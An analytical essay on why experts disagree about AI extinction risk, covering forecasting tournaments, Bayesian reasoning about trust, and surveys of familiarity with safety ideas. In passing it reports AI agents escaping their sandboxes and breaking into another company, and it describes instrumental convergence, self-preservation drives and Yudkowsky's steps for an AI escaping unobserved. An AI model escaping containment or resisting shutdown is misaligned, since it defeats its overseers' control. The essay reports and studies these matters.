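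Each group gave less weight to the other side's authorities than to its own. News about the superforecasters was 1.15% as informative as an oracle to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. News about the alignment researchers was 2.43% as informative as an oracle to the median concerned participant and not informative at all to the median skeptic. One skeptic said he was not sure why he should follow these researchers if they changed their minds, since their thinking did not convince him now. Whether the researchers would halve their estimates was also the question most likely to widen the gap. They probably won't, and the concerned participants would then become more worried while the skeptics stayed where they were.

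Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what evidence would have turned up by 2030, though they could not rule out that participants simply deferred to the group. If this interpretation is right, participants reasoned as Aumann's Alice and Bob do, inferring evidence from another person's credence, but mainly with people who already agreed with them.

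The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence, so answering one side's questions would often leave the other side's estimates unchanged. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 2%, but the median skeptic's would not change. Skeptics were more interested in whether lethal new technologies were coming and whether real AI systems had tried to gain power.

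### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, AI cutting the human population by half, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

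| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up to 100%. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, which suggests that the agreement is rough.

The two totals also cover different futures, so two people who both say "about a third" can still disagree about whether anyone now living is in danger of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. Skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that make life much worse. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% before 2100 must therefore come from outcomes that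 humanity survives.

Answers to the broader question show that the skeptics took AI seriously. Their median chance of AI outperforming people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned participants. But the skeptics doubted that AI would soon displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic expected this in 2450 and the median concerned participant in 2045, while three skeptics said it would never happen.

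### What has happened since

Some of the tournament's short-run questions have resolved, and AI has moved faster than either group expected. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to a secondary source, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

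This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will advance, especially the date of 2450, which relies on slow progress. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because most of the skeptics already expected very capable AI this century, and early medals do not show that such AI would try to kill anyone.

The institute now also surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and has asked them to predict what the panel will say in a later year. Such forecasts are easier to score than forecasts about the distant future, but they are easy to misread. A comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records one correction. The institute had presented 23% as the chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, but the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest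 match.

The question about evaluators could be answered yes at any time, but it cannot be answered no until the end of 2030, so the convergence that Blake and Yael could expect is still years away. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which is the kind of real-world demonstration that skeptics said would change their views. The break-in does not settle the question by itself, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one of the detailed criteria is much harder than the others for models built to run on specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

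A positive finding would affect most of the skeptics more than Blake. The skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at about 25%. The concerned group's odds would then be about 33 times the skeptics', down from 333 times. The groups would converge far more than they did in eight weeks of argument, but the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

The question about alignment researchers is open too. Nothing in Nanda's or Christiano's recent statements suggests that their estimates have halved.

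### Which conditions of the theorem the studies met

The 2023 study came closer to Aumann's conditions than any public dispute about AI. Everyone forecast the same event, with a written definition and a deadline. Participants explained their forecasts to one another on a forum and could revise them. They had no obvious reason to misreport, since the published study used aliases and their pay did not depend on their forecasts. Even so, their final credences may not have been common knowledge in Aumann's sense, because the study reports only a starting and a final forecast for the main question.

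The crux exercise also gave participants a little knowledge of what the others would say in other states of the world, which people in real disagreements almost never have. When Yael says that she would move to 19.4% if evaluators found nothing, the others can see how she expects to respond to evidence that does not yet exist. But a few dozen such answers are a very small sample of the states she might consider, and her predictions about herself may be wrong.

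The studies could not give participants a common prior, and the forecasts suggest that the participants did not have one. The institute asked how AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others took it as a warning of what such AI could do. People with a common prior and the same information would agree on the direction. Both camps were divided on this question, so even people on the same side weighed evidence differently.

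Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups began with different priors, got little new evidence from talking, and didn't trust each other's reasoning enough to change their estimates much. In the closing survey, seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but this evidently didn't lead them to treat the other group's credences as evidence.

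## Whether the experts trust one another as honest and competent

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study argued for eight weeks and still did not trust one another's reasoning enough to change their forecasts much. The best-known AI researchers argue in public, often with companies or reputations at stake. The demand to converge applies to them only if they have mutual regard, meaning that each believes the other is honest and competent, and knows that the other believes the same of them.

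Mutual trust between experts has three parts, and any of them can be missing. Each expert must believe that the other is sincere, meaning that he states the estimate he holds. Each must also believe that the other can judge AI catastrophe risk well, which takes more than skill at building neural networks. Finally, each must know that the other considers him sincere and competent.

A critic can say that someone is mistaken without denying that they are honest and competent. Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun made this kind of criticism in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superpowered system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. Hanson had argued much the same against Yudkowsky, whom he respected. A critic who says that an expert is paid to hold a view denies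 the expert's sincerity, and one who says that the expert has not read the arguments denies their competence.

### Sincerity

In autumn 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that large technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition and bring on strict regulation. In the argument that followed, which VentureBeat covered, LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that "lying is a big word that I haven't used" and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. That same year he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", according to DailyAI. LeCun's two statements are compatible, since a frightened executive may lobby for rules that also suit his company.

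LeCun was gentler with his fellow Turing Award winners. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open-source code, Business Insider reported. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun conceded that they were sincere. Some independent evidence of Hinton's sincerity is that he gave up his job at Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to the introduction to PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023).

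Experts who worry about catastrophe make similar accusations. Hinton told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money", a remark repeated in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Hinton is mainly criticizing how they act, but his remark also implies that any of them who plays down the danger in public is being insincere. Bengio has written that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding AI up.

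Suppose a listener accepts that a speaker might be insincere. A sincere laboratory head, say, would warn of extinction with probability 80% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. A head who treats the warning as marketing would issue it either way, which gives a ratio of 1. A listener who considers the two equally likely should average the probabilities before dividing:

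(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The more the listener suspects that the warning is marketing, the closer the ratio gets to 1, but it never falls below 1. So even if she is sure it is an advertisement, she has no reason to become less worried than she was before she heard it. She still has to judge any arguments that came with it on their merits.

The charge that AI companies warn of catastrophe as marketing is weaker than it was in 2023. LeCun himself now calls the warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", according to Forlini. If he is right that they frighten the public and hurt the industry, profit is an unlikely motive for them. Kennedy (2026) writes in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic warns of the dangers of its own technology.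 Kennedy remarks that investors in the company's recent stock market offering can't complain that its chief executive didn't warn them. A warning could still help a company by making its product sound powerful, or by inviting rules that only large firms can meet, but neither motive explains why Bengio, a university professor, gives the same warning.

### Competence

LeCun's recent attacks are mostly on other experts' judgment. He called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. He also spoke of "paranoia" among people at AI laboratories who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. But he also said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", which could be an attack on their honesty or only on their open-mindedness.

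LeCun has evidence for one of his complaints. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents got out this summer because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar criticism the same week. Both sides can accept this, but it doesn't help LeCun's case on extinction much, because people worried about extinction can reply that companies unable to contain today's agents are unlikely to control more capable ones.

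Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton in September, "All of his predictions have been wrong." He called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction until it happened.

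A record of failed predictions would be a good reason to trust Hinton less. But humanity's survival so far can't show that an estimate of a 10% chance over several decades was wrong, and Huang's "all" is hard to reconcile with Hinton's example. Hinton's bus analogy explains why a 10% risk would matter, but it gives no reason to think the risk is 10%.

The two men may also disagree less than they sound. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang has said there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. Someone who expects the danger to come in the 2030s or 2040s could accept both that claim and Hinton's estimate. Huang said that a claim's coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific", and Hinton suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Huang's remark is true and Hinton's is plausible,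 but neither addresses the difference in dates or bears on the probability.

The fullest published answer to the skeptics is Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which goes through more than a dozen objections, among them that human-level AI is centuries away and that companies will only build well-behaved systems. Bengio refers to "my friend Yann LeCun" and their many debates, but he also says that many of the arguments for not worrying are "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger", without a convincing chain of reasoning.

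Later in the same essay, Bengio defends using the median estimate of 5% from a survey of AI researchers. He writes that experts absorb an understanding of the world and apply intuition to it "in ways that can be very valuable". If that is a good reason to give some weight to the researchers who answered 5%, it is also a reason to give some weight to those who answered 0%. Bengio could reply that dismissing the danger takes very strong evidence, while a small probability of extinction is enough to justify precautions. That is a sound argument about what to do, but it doesn't make a skeptic's intuition any less informative about how likely the danger is.

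Some criticisms that look like attacks on competence concern only the effects of talking about the risk, so a person could agree with them and still put the risk at 20%. In a public Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark faced LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias, which AI is already causing. Huang similarly complained that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

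Mitchell also pointed out that researchers in the 1960s wrongly thought human-level AI was close. This bears on the competence of the whole profession, including LeCun. Bengio admits in his essay that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself among them, expected capabilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. Researchers have at different times been too optimistic and too pessimistic about the pace of AI, so outsiders have reason to doubt any confident forecast from them.

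### Who counts as an expert

At least three groups claim relevant competence. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work. Safety researchers have spent the most time on how they could go wrong. Forecasters have proven accuracy, though mostly on short-run questions. Each group can also point to competence that the others lack.

Both camps have tried to win this argument by showing how many experts agree with them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* introduces the signatories by their credentials, among them people who wrote the standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists, and reports that no leaders from Meta had signed. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t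 agree on how dangerous it is*, LeCun, who worked at Meta, later wrote a Facebook post asking experts who doubt the extinction threat to speak up, which started one of his debates with Bengio.

The list of signatories is good evidence that the worry is not a fringe one. It is poor evidence for any particular estimate, since the statement doesn't contain one and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. Most of the signatories' credentials are also for building AI, and Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that answering a poll on these probabilities takes background in several fields besides AI. The press release does list professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, which fits better with his view.

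If he is right, almost nobody is fully competent, and each group has something the others need. Their disagreement should then give all of them a reason to revise their views. In practice, it lets each side choose the standard by which its own people are the experts, even if everyone is honest. One skeptic in the 2023 study saw no reason to follow alignment researchers even if those researchers changed their minds.

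Another approach is to ignore credentials and judge the arguments. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, defended this approach in a reply to a critic who thought that people worried about AI look like cranks. It said that argument "screens off" authority, meaning that once a listener has heard someone's reasons, it matters much less how respectable he looked beforehand. This works well when the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, as with a proof in school geometry. On AI catastrophe, able people hear the same arguments and judge them differently, so a listener who relies on her own assessment is trusting her judgment over that of able people who disagree with her, when the quality of her judgment is part of the disagreement.

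### Whether each side knows that the other respects it

The pioneers still have a good deal of personal regard for one another. In 2023, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends. But someone can think a friend has lost his judgment about AI risk, and the theorem requires them to trust each other's judgment on that subject.

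The nine-state example shows why each person must know that the other takes him seriously. Bob learned something when Alice repeated her 1/3 only because he knew his own announcement could have changed her mind. If he had thought she wasn't listening, he would have stayed at 1/2. Similarly, when LeCun says he is still not worried, Amodei can take this as a sign that his own reasons are weaker than he thought only if he believes LeCun weighed them. Amodei has little reason to believe that after LeCun called him deluded.

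The best attempt to build this kind of knowledge in public was a conversation between Hinton and Ng in June 2023. Ng opposed pausing AI development and was much less worried than Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine, they still agreed that AI researchers should seek a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had done on climate change. They would have had no reason to seek one together unless each valued the other's opinion.

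Not much came of it. A few months later Ng accused companies of lying, though not Hinton, who no longer worked for one. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers still split almost evenly over whether the risk is as high as 10%. Climate scientists also had decades of temperature measurements, which goodwill can't supply.

### Inferring incompetence from disagreement

The two camps' distrust of each other helps explain why they don't converge, but it doesn't show that either camp deserves to be distrusted. Each may distrust the other largely because they disagree. For example, a skeptic might decide that anyone who expects extinction must reason badly, and then ignore what such people say about extinction. This is circular, because she uses her own answer to the disputed question to dismiss the evidence against it.

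A similar inference is legitimate, and the difference is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. A skeptic gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. She meets a researcher who she thinks is 80% likely to be competent. Competent researchers are right about such claims 90% of the time, and incompetent ones are right half the time. He tells her that the claim is true.

A competent researcher would be unlikely to say this, by her lights. The chance is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.8%, against 50% for an incompetent one. Bayes' rule therefore lowers her trust in him:

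(0.8 × 0.108) / (0.8 × 0.108 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 46%

His statement should also raise her credence in the claim from 1% to 4.4%. With her original 80% trust in him, the statement is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She should make both changes at once.

The mistake is to lower her trust to 46% first and then use the lower figure to decide how much his statement counts. She has now used the same disagreement twice:

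| | Trust in the researcher | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before he speaks | 80% | 1% |
| Correct response | 46% | 4.4% |
| Using the disagreement twice | 46% | 2.2% |

If she keeps going around the circle, her trust falls toward zero and her credence returns to 1%, as though he had never spoken.

Even when people respond correctly to disagreement, each side can lose trust in the other. Suppose a concerned listener gives the claim 90% and hears an equally trusted researcher deny it. Her trust in him falls from 80% to 59%. A skeptic would likewise lose trust in a researcher who affirmed the claim, although each listener has learned only that the researcher disagrees. Someone who began at 50% would have lost no trust in either researcher. How incompetent a person thinks her opponents are therefore depends partly on how confident she already was.

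Many people are also harder to dismiss than one. If three researchers told the skeptic that the claim was true, and their errors were independent, her credence should rise from 1% to about 49%. To stay near 1%, she needs a reason to think that they all made the same mistake. LeCun's charge against effective altruism would be such a reason, because a shared ideology could mislead a whole laboratory. But Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an adherent and that Anthropic says its employees hold a diverse range of views. In any case, effective altruism is less likely to explain the concern of Hinton or of the textbook authors who signed the 2023 statement. Those who are concerned can likewise attribute the skeptics' shared view to the money to be made from AI, though that explanation fits Huang better than it fits a superforecaster.

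An expert can reasonably infer that people who disagree with her are incompetent if her confidence rests on evidence that doesn't depend on them. If a man insists to a chemist that water is an element, she can conclude that he knows little chemistry, because anyone can repeat the experiments that prove him wrong. She can then reasonably discount what he says about other compounds. Nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction, so an expert whose credence is 1% or 90% can't use that credence alone to judge that those who disagree are incompetent.

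Researchers can test each other's competence on related questions that have answers, such as what current systems can do, how earlier forecasts turned out, and whether a person can state the opposing case in a form its supporters accept. So far, both camps have done poorly on these tests. Bengio did not foresee ChatGPT's abilities, and the superforecasters were off by ten years in their forecast for the mathematics Olympiad. Some individuals may still deserve distrust, and Ng may have been right about particular companies. But the estimate that Hinton or LeCun gave for extinction risk is not enough reason to dismiss his views on it.

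## Unshared models and unequal knowledge of the arguments

Even experts who trusted each other completely could learn little from an estimate alone. Aumann's Alice and Bob could work back from a probability to the evidence behind it, but an AI researcher can't do that when a colleague says "20%". The colleague's estimate comes from his understanding of how AI systems work and how the companies building them behave. If he has never explained that understanding to her, it is an unshared model, and they may disagree only because each knows things the other doesn't.

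### What a bare estimate conveys

Suppose a skeptic who gives AI catastrophe 1% hears a colleague put it at 20%. She trusts him and would accept his evidence if she knew what it was. How far she should move depends on where he started:

| His prior | Likelihood ratio of his evidence | His estimate | Her credence if she had his evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.25 | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 1% |
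| 60% | 1/6 | 20% | 0.17% |

In the first row, he has found strong evidence of danger. In the last, he began as a pessimist and found reassuring evidence, which should make her even less worried. If she doesn't know which row applies, she can hardly tell from his 20% whether to raise or lower her own estimate. She also needs to know whether his evidence is separate from hers, because if they have read the same papers, she has already counted it.

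Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, model honest, rational people who can't see one another's priors. Each person has a prior guess about some quantity, receives a private signal about it and announces a weighted average of the two. If guess and signal carry equal weight, someone who announces 50 might have had a guess of 30 and a signal of 70, or the reverse. Listeners who know the speaker's prior can work out the signal exactly, but others can only estimate it.

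If people's priors are unrelated, talking beyond the first round doesn't help. Others can already predict how each person will combine the first-round figures, so a second announcement adds nothing, and some of the evidence is never revealed. If priors are correlated, each person's reaction to the others' figures depends on what he thinks their priors are, which depends on his own prior. His reaction therefore reveals his prior, and eventually all the evidence is revealed. This takes more rounds, and much more statistical skill, than when people can see one another's priors. They may still disagree at the end, because their priors differ.

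The problem is worst in large groups. When many people with unrelated priors each hold a small part of a fixed amount of evidence, their announcements reflect almost only their priors, and they end up about as far apart as if nobody had learned or said anything. A survey of thousands of AI researchers could have this problem. The researchers' priors are probably correlated because they have similar training, but a survey that asks each of them once has no later rounds in which the evidence could emerge.

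Sethi and Yildiz also consider two groups whose members can see priors only within their own group. In a large population, talking makes beliefs within each group more alike but moves the two groups' beliefs further apart for a while, even if both groups began with the same range of priors. Safety researchers and other machine learning researchers may be in a similar position. Seeing one another's priors reduces disagreement on average, but it can increase disagreement when two people agree only because they misjudge each other's priors.

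### Familiarity with safety arguments

Field tested part of this explanation by asking AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the worry about catastrophe. Of the 1,090 people invited, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program where Field carried out the survey.

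Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. An AI can't finish a task once someone has switched it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of the concept. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% had little or no familiarity with scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people.

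The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts.

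These clusters are tendencies and don't divide the experts into two camps. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Experts who don't know a term may also still know the idea or the field it comes from. Of the respondents, 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, but they were hardly ignorant of machine learning. Self-preservation drives were expected to emerge by 51%, so some of them evidently knew the idea of instrumental convergence without its name.

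Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to learn the concept, since worried people have more reason to read about safety and go into safety research. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the belief statements. A few very worried people who knew every term could produce much of such a weak correlation. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could equally attribute those respondents' worry to unfamiliarity with machine learning.

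The same survey included a more direct test, in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies; and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance.

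If skeptics were calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have had some effect. But an experiment this small would miss a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. Some of the written comments are more informative, because they came from people who had understood an argument and rejected one of its premises. One participant complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another compared its reasoning to old predictions that computers would match the brain once they had enough transistors.

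### Where opposing arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the arguments experts give rather than the terms they recognize. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, apart from two they couldn't obtain. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI. The models then broke the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model, GPT-4.1, settled the final version. Each premise is a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

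The models next paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, even if the two speakers had never met. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched those pairs for premises that couldn't both be true. A conflict between premises is a root divergence if it doesn't depend on another conflict in the same pair.

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows how this works. LeCun concludes that people overstate catastrophic risks, which gradual development can keep manageable. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments, three of them roots:

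1. **Forecast.** LeCun expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as capability rises. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, start modifying themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
2. **Causal.** LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure leaves no second chance.
3. **Factual.** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy's answer is the same.

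In the models' analysis, the other four conflicts stem from the first. One of those four is between analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

This map of the argument is useful, but parts of it are doubtful. AI systems could both improve gradually and modify themselves, so the first root is not a real contradiction. The second and third both set a claim of LeCun's against the same premise of Yampolskiy's, and may be one disagreement. The two conclusions are also compatible. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is the same every year, a 0.1% annual chance adds up to about 10% over a century. Someone could call that manageable and still agree that nobody can guarantee safety for that long. A 1% annual chance adds up to 63%, and Yampolskiy's 99%, if that figure covers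 a century, would require about 4.5% a year. The two men's estimates differ mainly in this annual rate, and neither argument, as the models extracted it, contains a figure for it.

Koçak and colleagues also allow for what people talk about most. LeCun and Yampolskiy's arguments contain 23 premises between them, of which 12 are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one a definition. If conflicts fell on premises at random, about half would be factual, but only one of the three roots is. The same comparison across all the existential-risk pairs gives these averages, with definitions making up the remainder:

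| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The differences in the first four rows are larger than chance would explain, even allowing for each conclusion appearing in many pairs. Opponents seldom disagree about what has already happened. This counts against the simplest version of the unshared-knowledge explanation, in which one side has facts the other lacks.

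The podcast evidence fits a subtler version of this explanation better. Across all AI topics on the podcast, 76% of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones, so they often left out the kind of premise that opponents disagree about most. However, the 76% doesn't measure misunderstanding, because speakers also leave out what everyone already knows. The models also inferred the missing premises by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent, which may make some arguments look more coherent than they were.

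Koçak and colleagues report no human check of the conflicts, which are their main result. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and more problems had turned up in an earlier round on the same summaries. For existential risk, the two worker models both found the conflict about 74% of the time and agreed on exactly which premises it involved 60% of the time. The two models might also make the same mistakes. The finding that causal claims and forecasts matter more than facts is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

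Koçak and colleagues describe the debate on existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists argue, for example, that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists argue that goals and abilities nobody intended can emerge in training. Field surveyed a different group of experts and found much the same division, with one cluster seeing AI as a tool and the other seeing it as an agent. But neither side has a single model that it could share with the other. The pessimists' most common mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no room for humans, supports only 14 of more than a hundred pessimistic conclusions.

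Some opponents disagree about which arguments are worth considering. The investor Marc Andreessen said on the podcast that claims of existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky described specific steps by which an AI would find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of their sandboxes and into another company's systems, so at least the early steps were testable, though unobserved self-improvement is harder to test safely.

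### Two forecasts side by side

In 2025 two groups with opposing views of AI's future wrote out their models together. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the "AI 2027" authors to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk magazine published that November. It lists eleven points on which they all agree.

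Much of the apparent disagreement came from not stating whether a claim applied before or after strong AGI is built. The authors define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They all agree that AI will be a more or less normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that a world with strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

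The remaining disagreement was causal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because building it requires real-world feedback, which limits the pace. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the "AI 2027" side, describes this disagreement as "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing in one heading that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another.

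The statement makes agreement look easier than it is. Several of its points are only that something is possible, or that nobody would be very surprised by it, which people with quite different credences can accept. It also gives no probability of catastrophe, so it can't show whether the authors' estimates of that risk moved closer together.

News from the next few years may not bring the two sides together, because they expect much of the same progress. Both thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it under standard conditions, up from under 1% for the best model in March. Both sides had allowed for such fast progress, so it gives neither much reason to move toward the other. Their shared forecasts can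 also be wrong. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published this October, written by an unreleased model, may already be evidence against that.

### How much better communication would change

Field's figures give a rough upper bound on how much teaching safety concepts could change respondents' views. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If knowing the concept caused the whole difference, teaching it to everyone would cut agreement across the sample from 35% to 15%. The same calculation for instrumental convergence would reduce the share who expect AIs to remain tools without goals of their own only from 37% to 29%. Education might therefore change many minds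 about particular mechanisms, such as turning an AI off, but far fewer about whether AI is just a tool. The true effects are probably smaller, since some respondents who knew the concepts had read about them because they were already worried.

Some people disagree even though they already know each other's arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, each side could list the other's best arguments, and their forecasts still hardly moved. LeCun has debated Bengio many times. If unshared models explain such disagreements, those models must include something that a list of arguments doesn't convey, such as a feel for how quickly engineers fix problems or how strange trained systems can be. Such knowledge is real, and Hanson and Yudkowsky could not fully describe each other's views after months of debate. But either side can claim to have it, so the claim has to be tested before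 it can explain the disagreement.

One possible test is to ask each person to predict how an opponent will respond to a piece of evidence that neither has seen. A person who understands the other's model should do well, as Bob would with Alice. If opponents predicted each other accurately and still disagreed, unshared models could not be the main reason. Neither Field's survey nor the podcast study included such a test.

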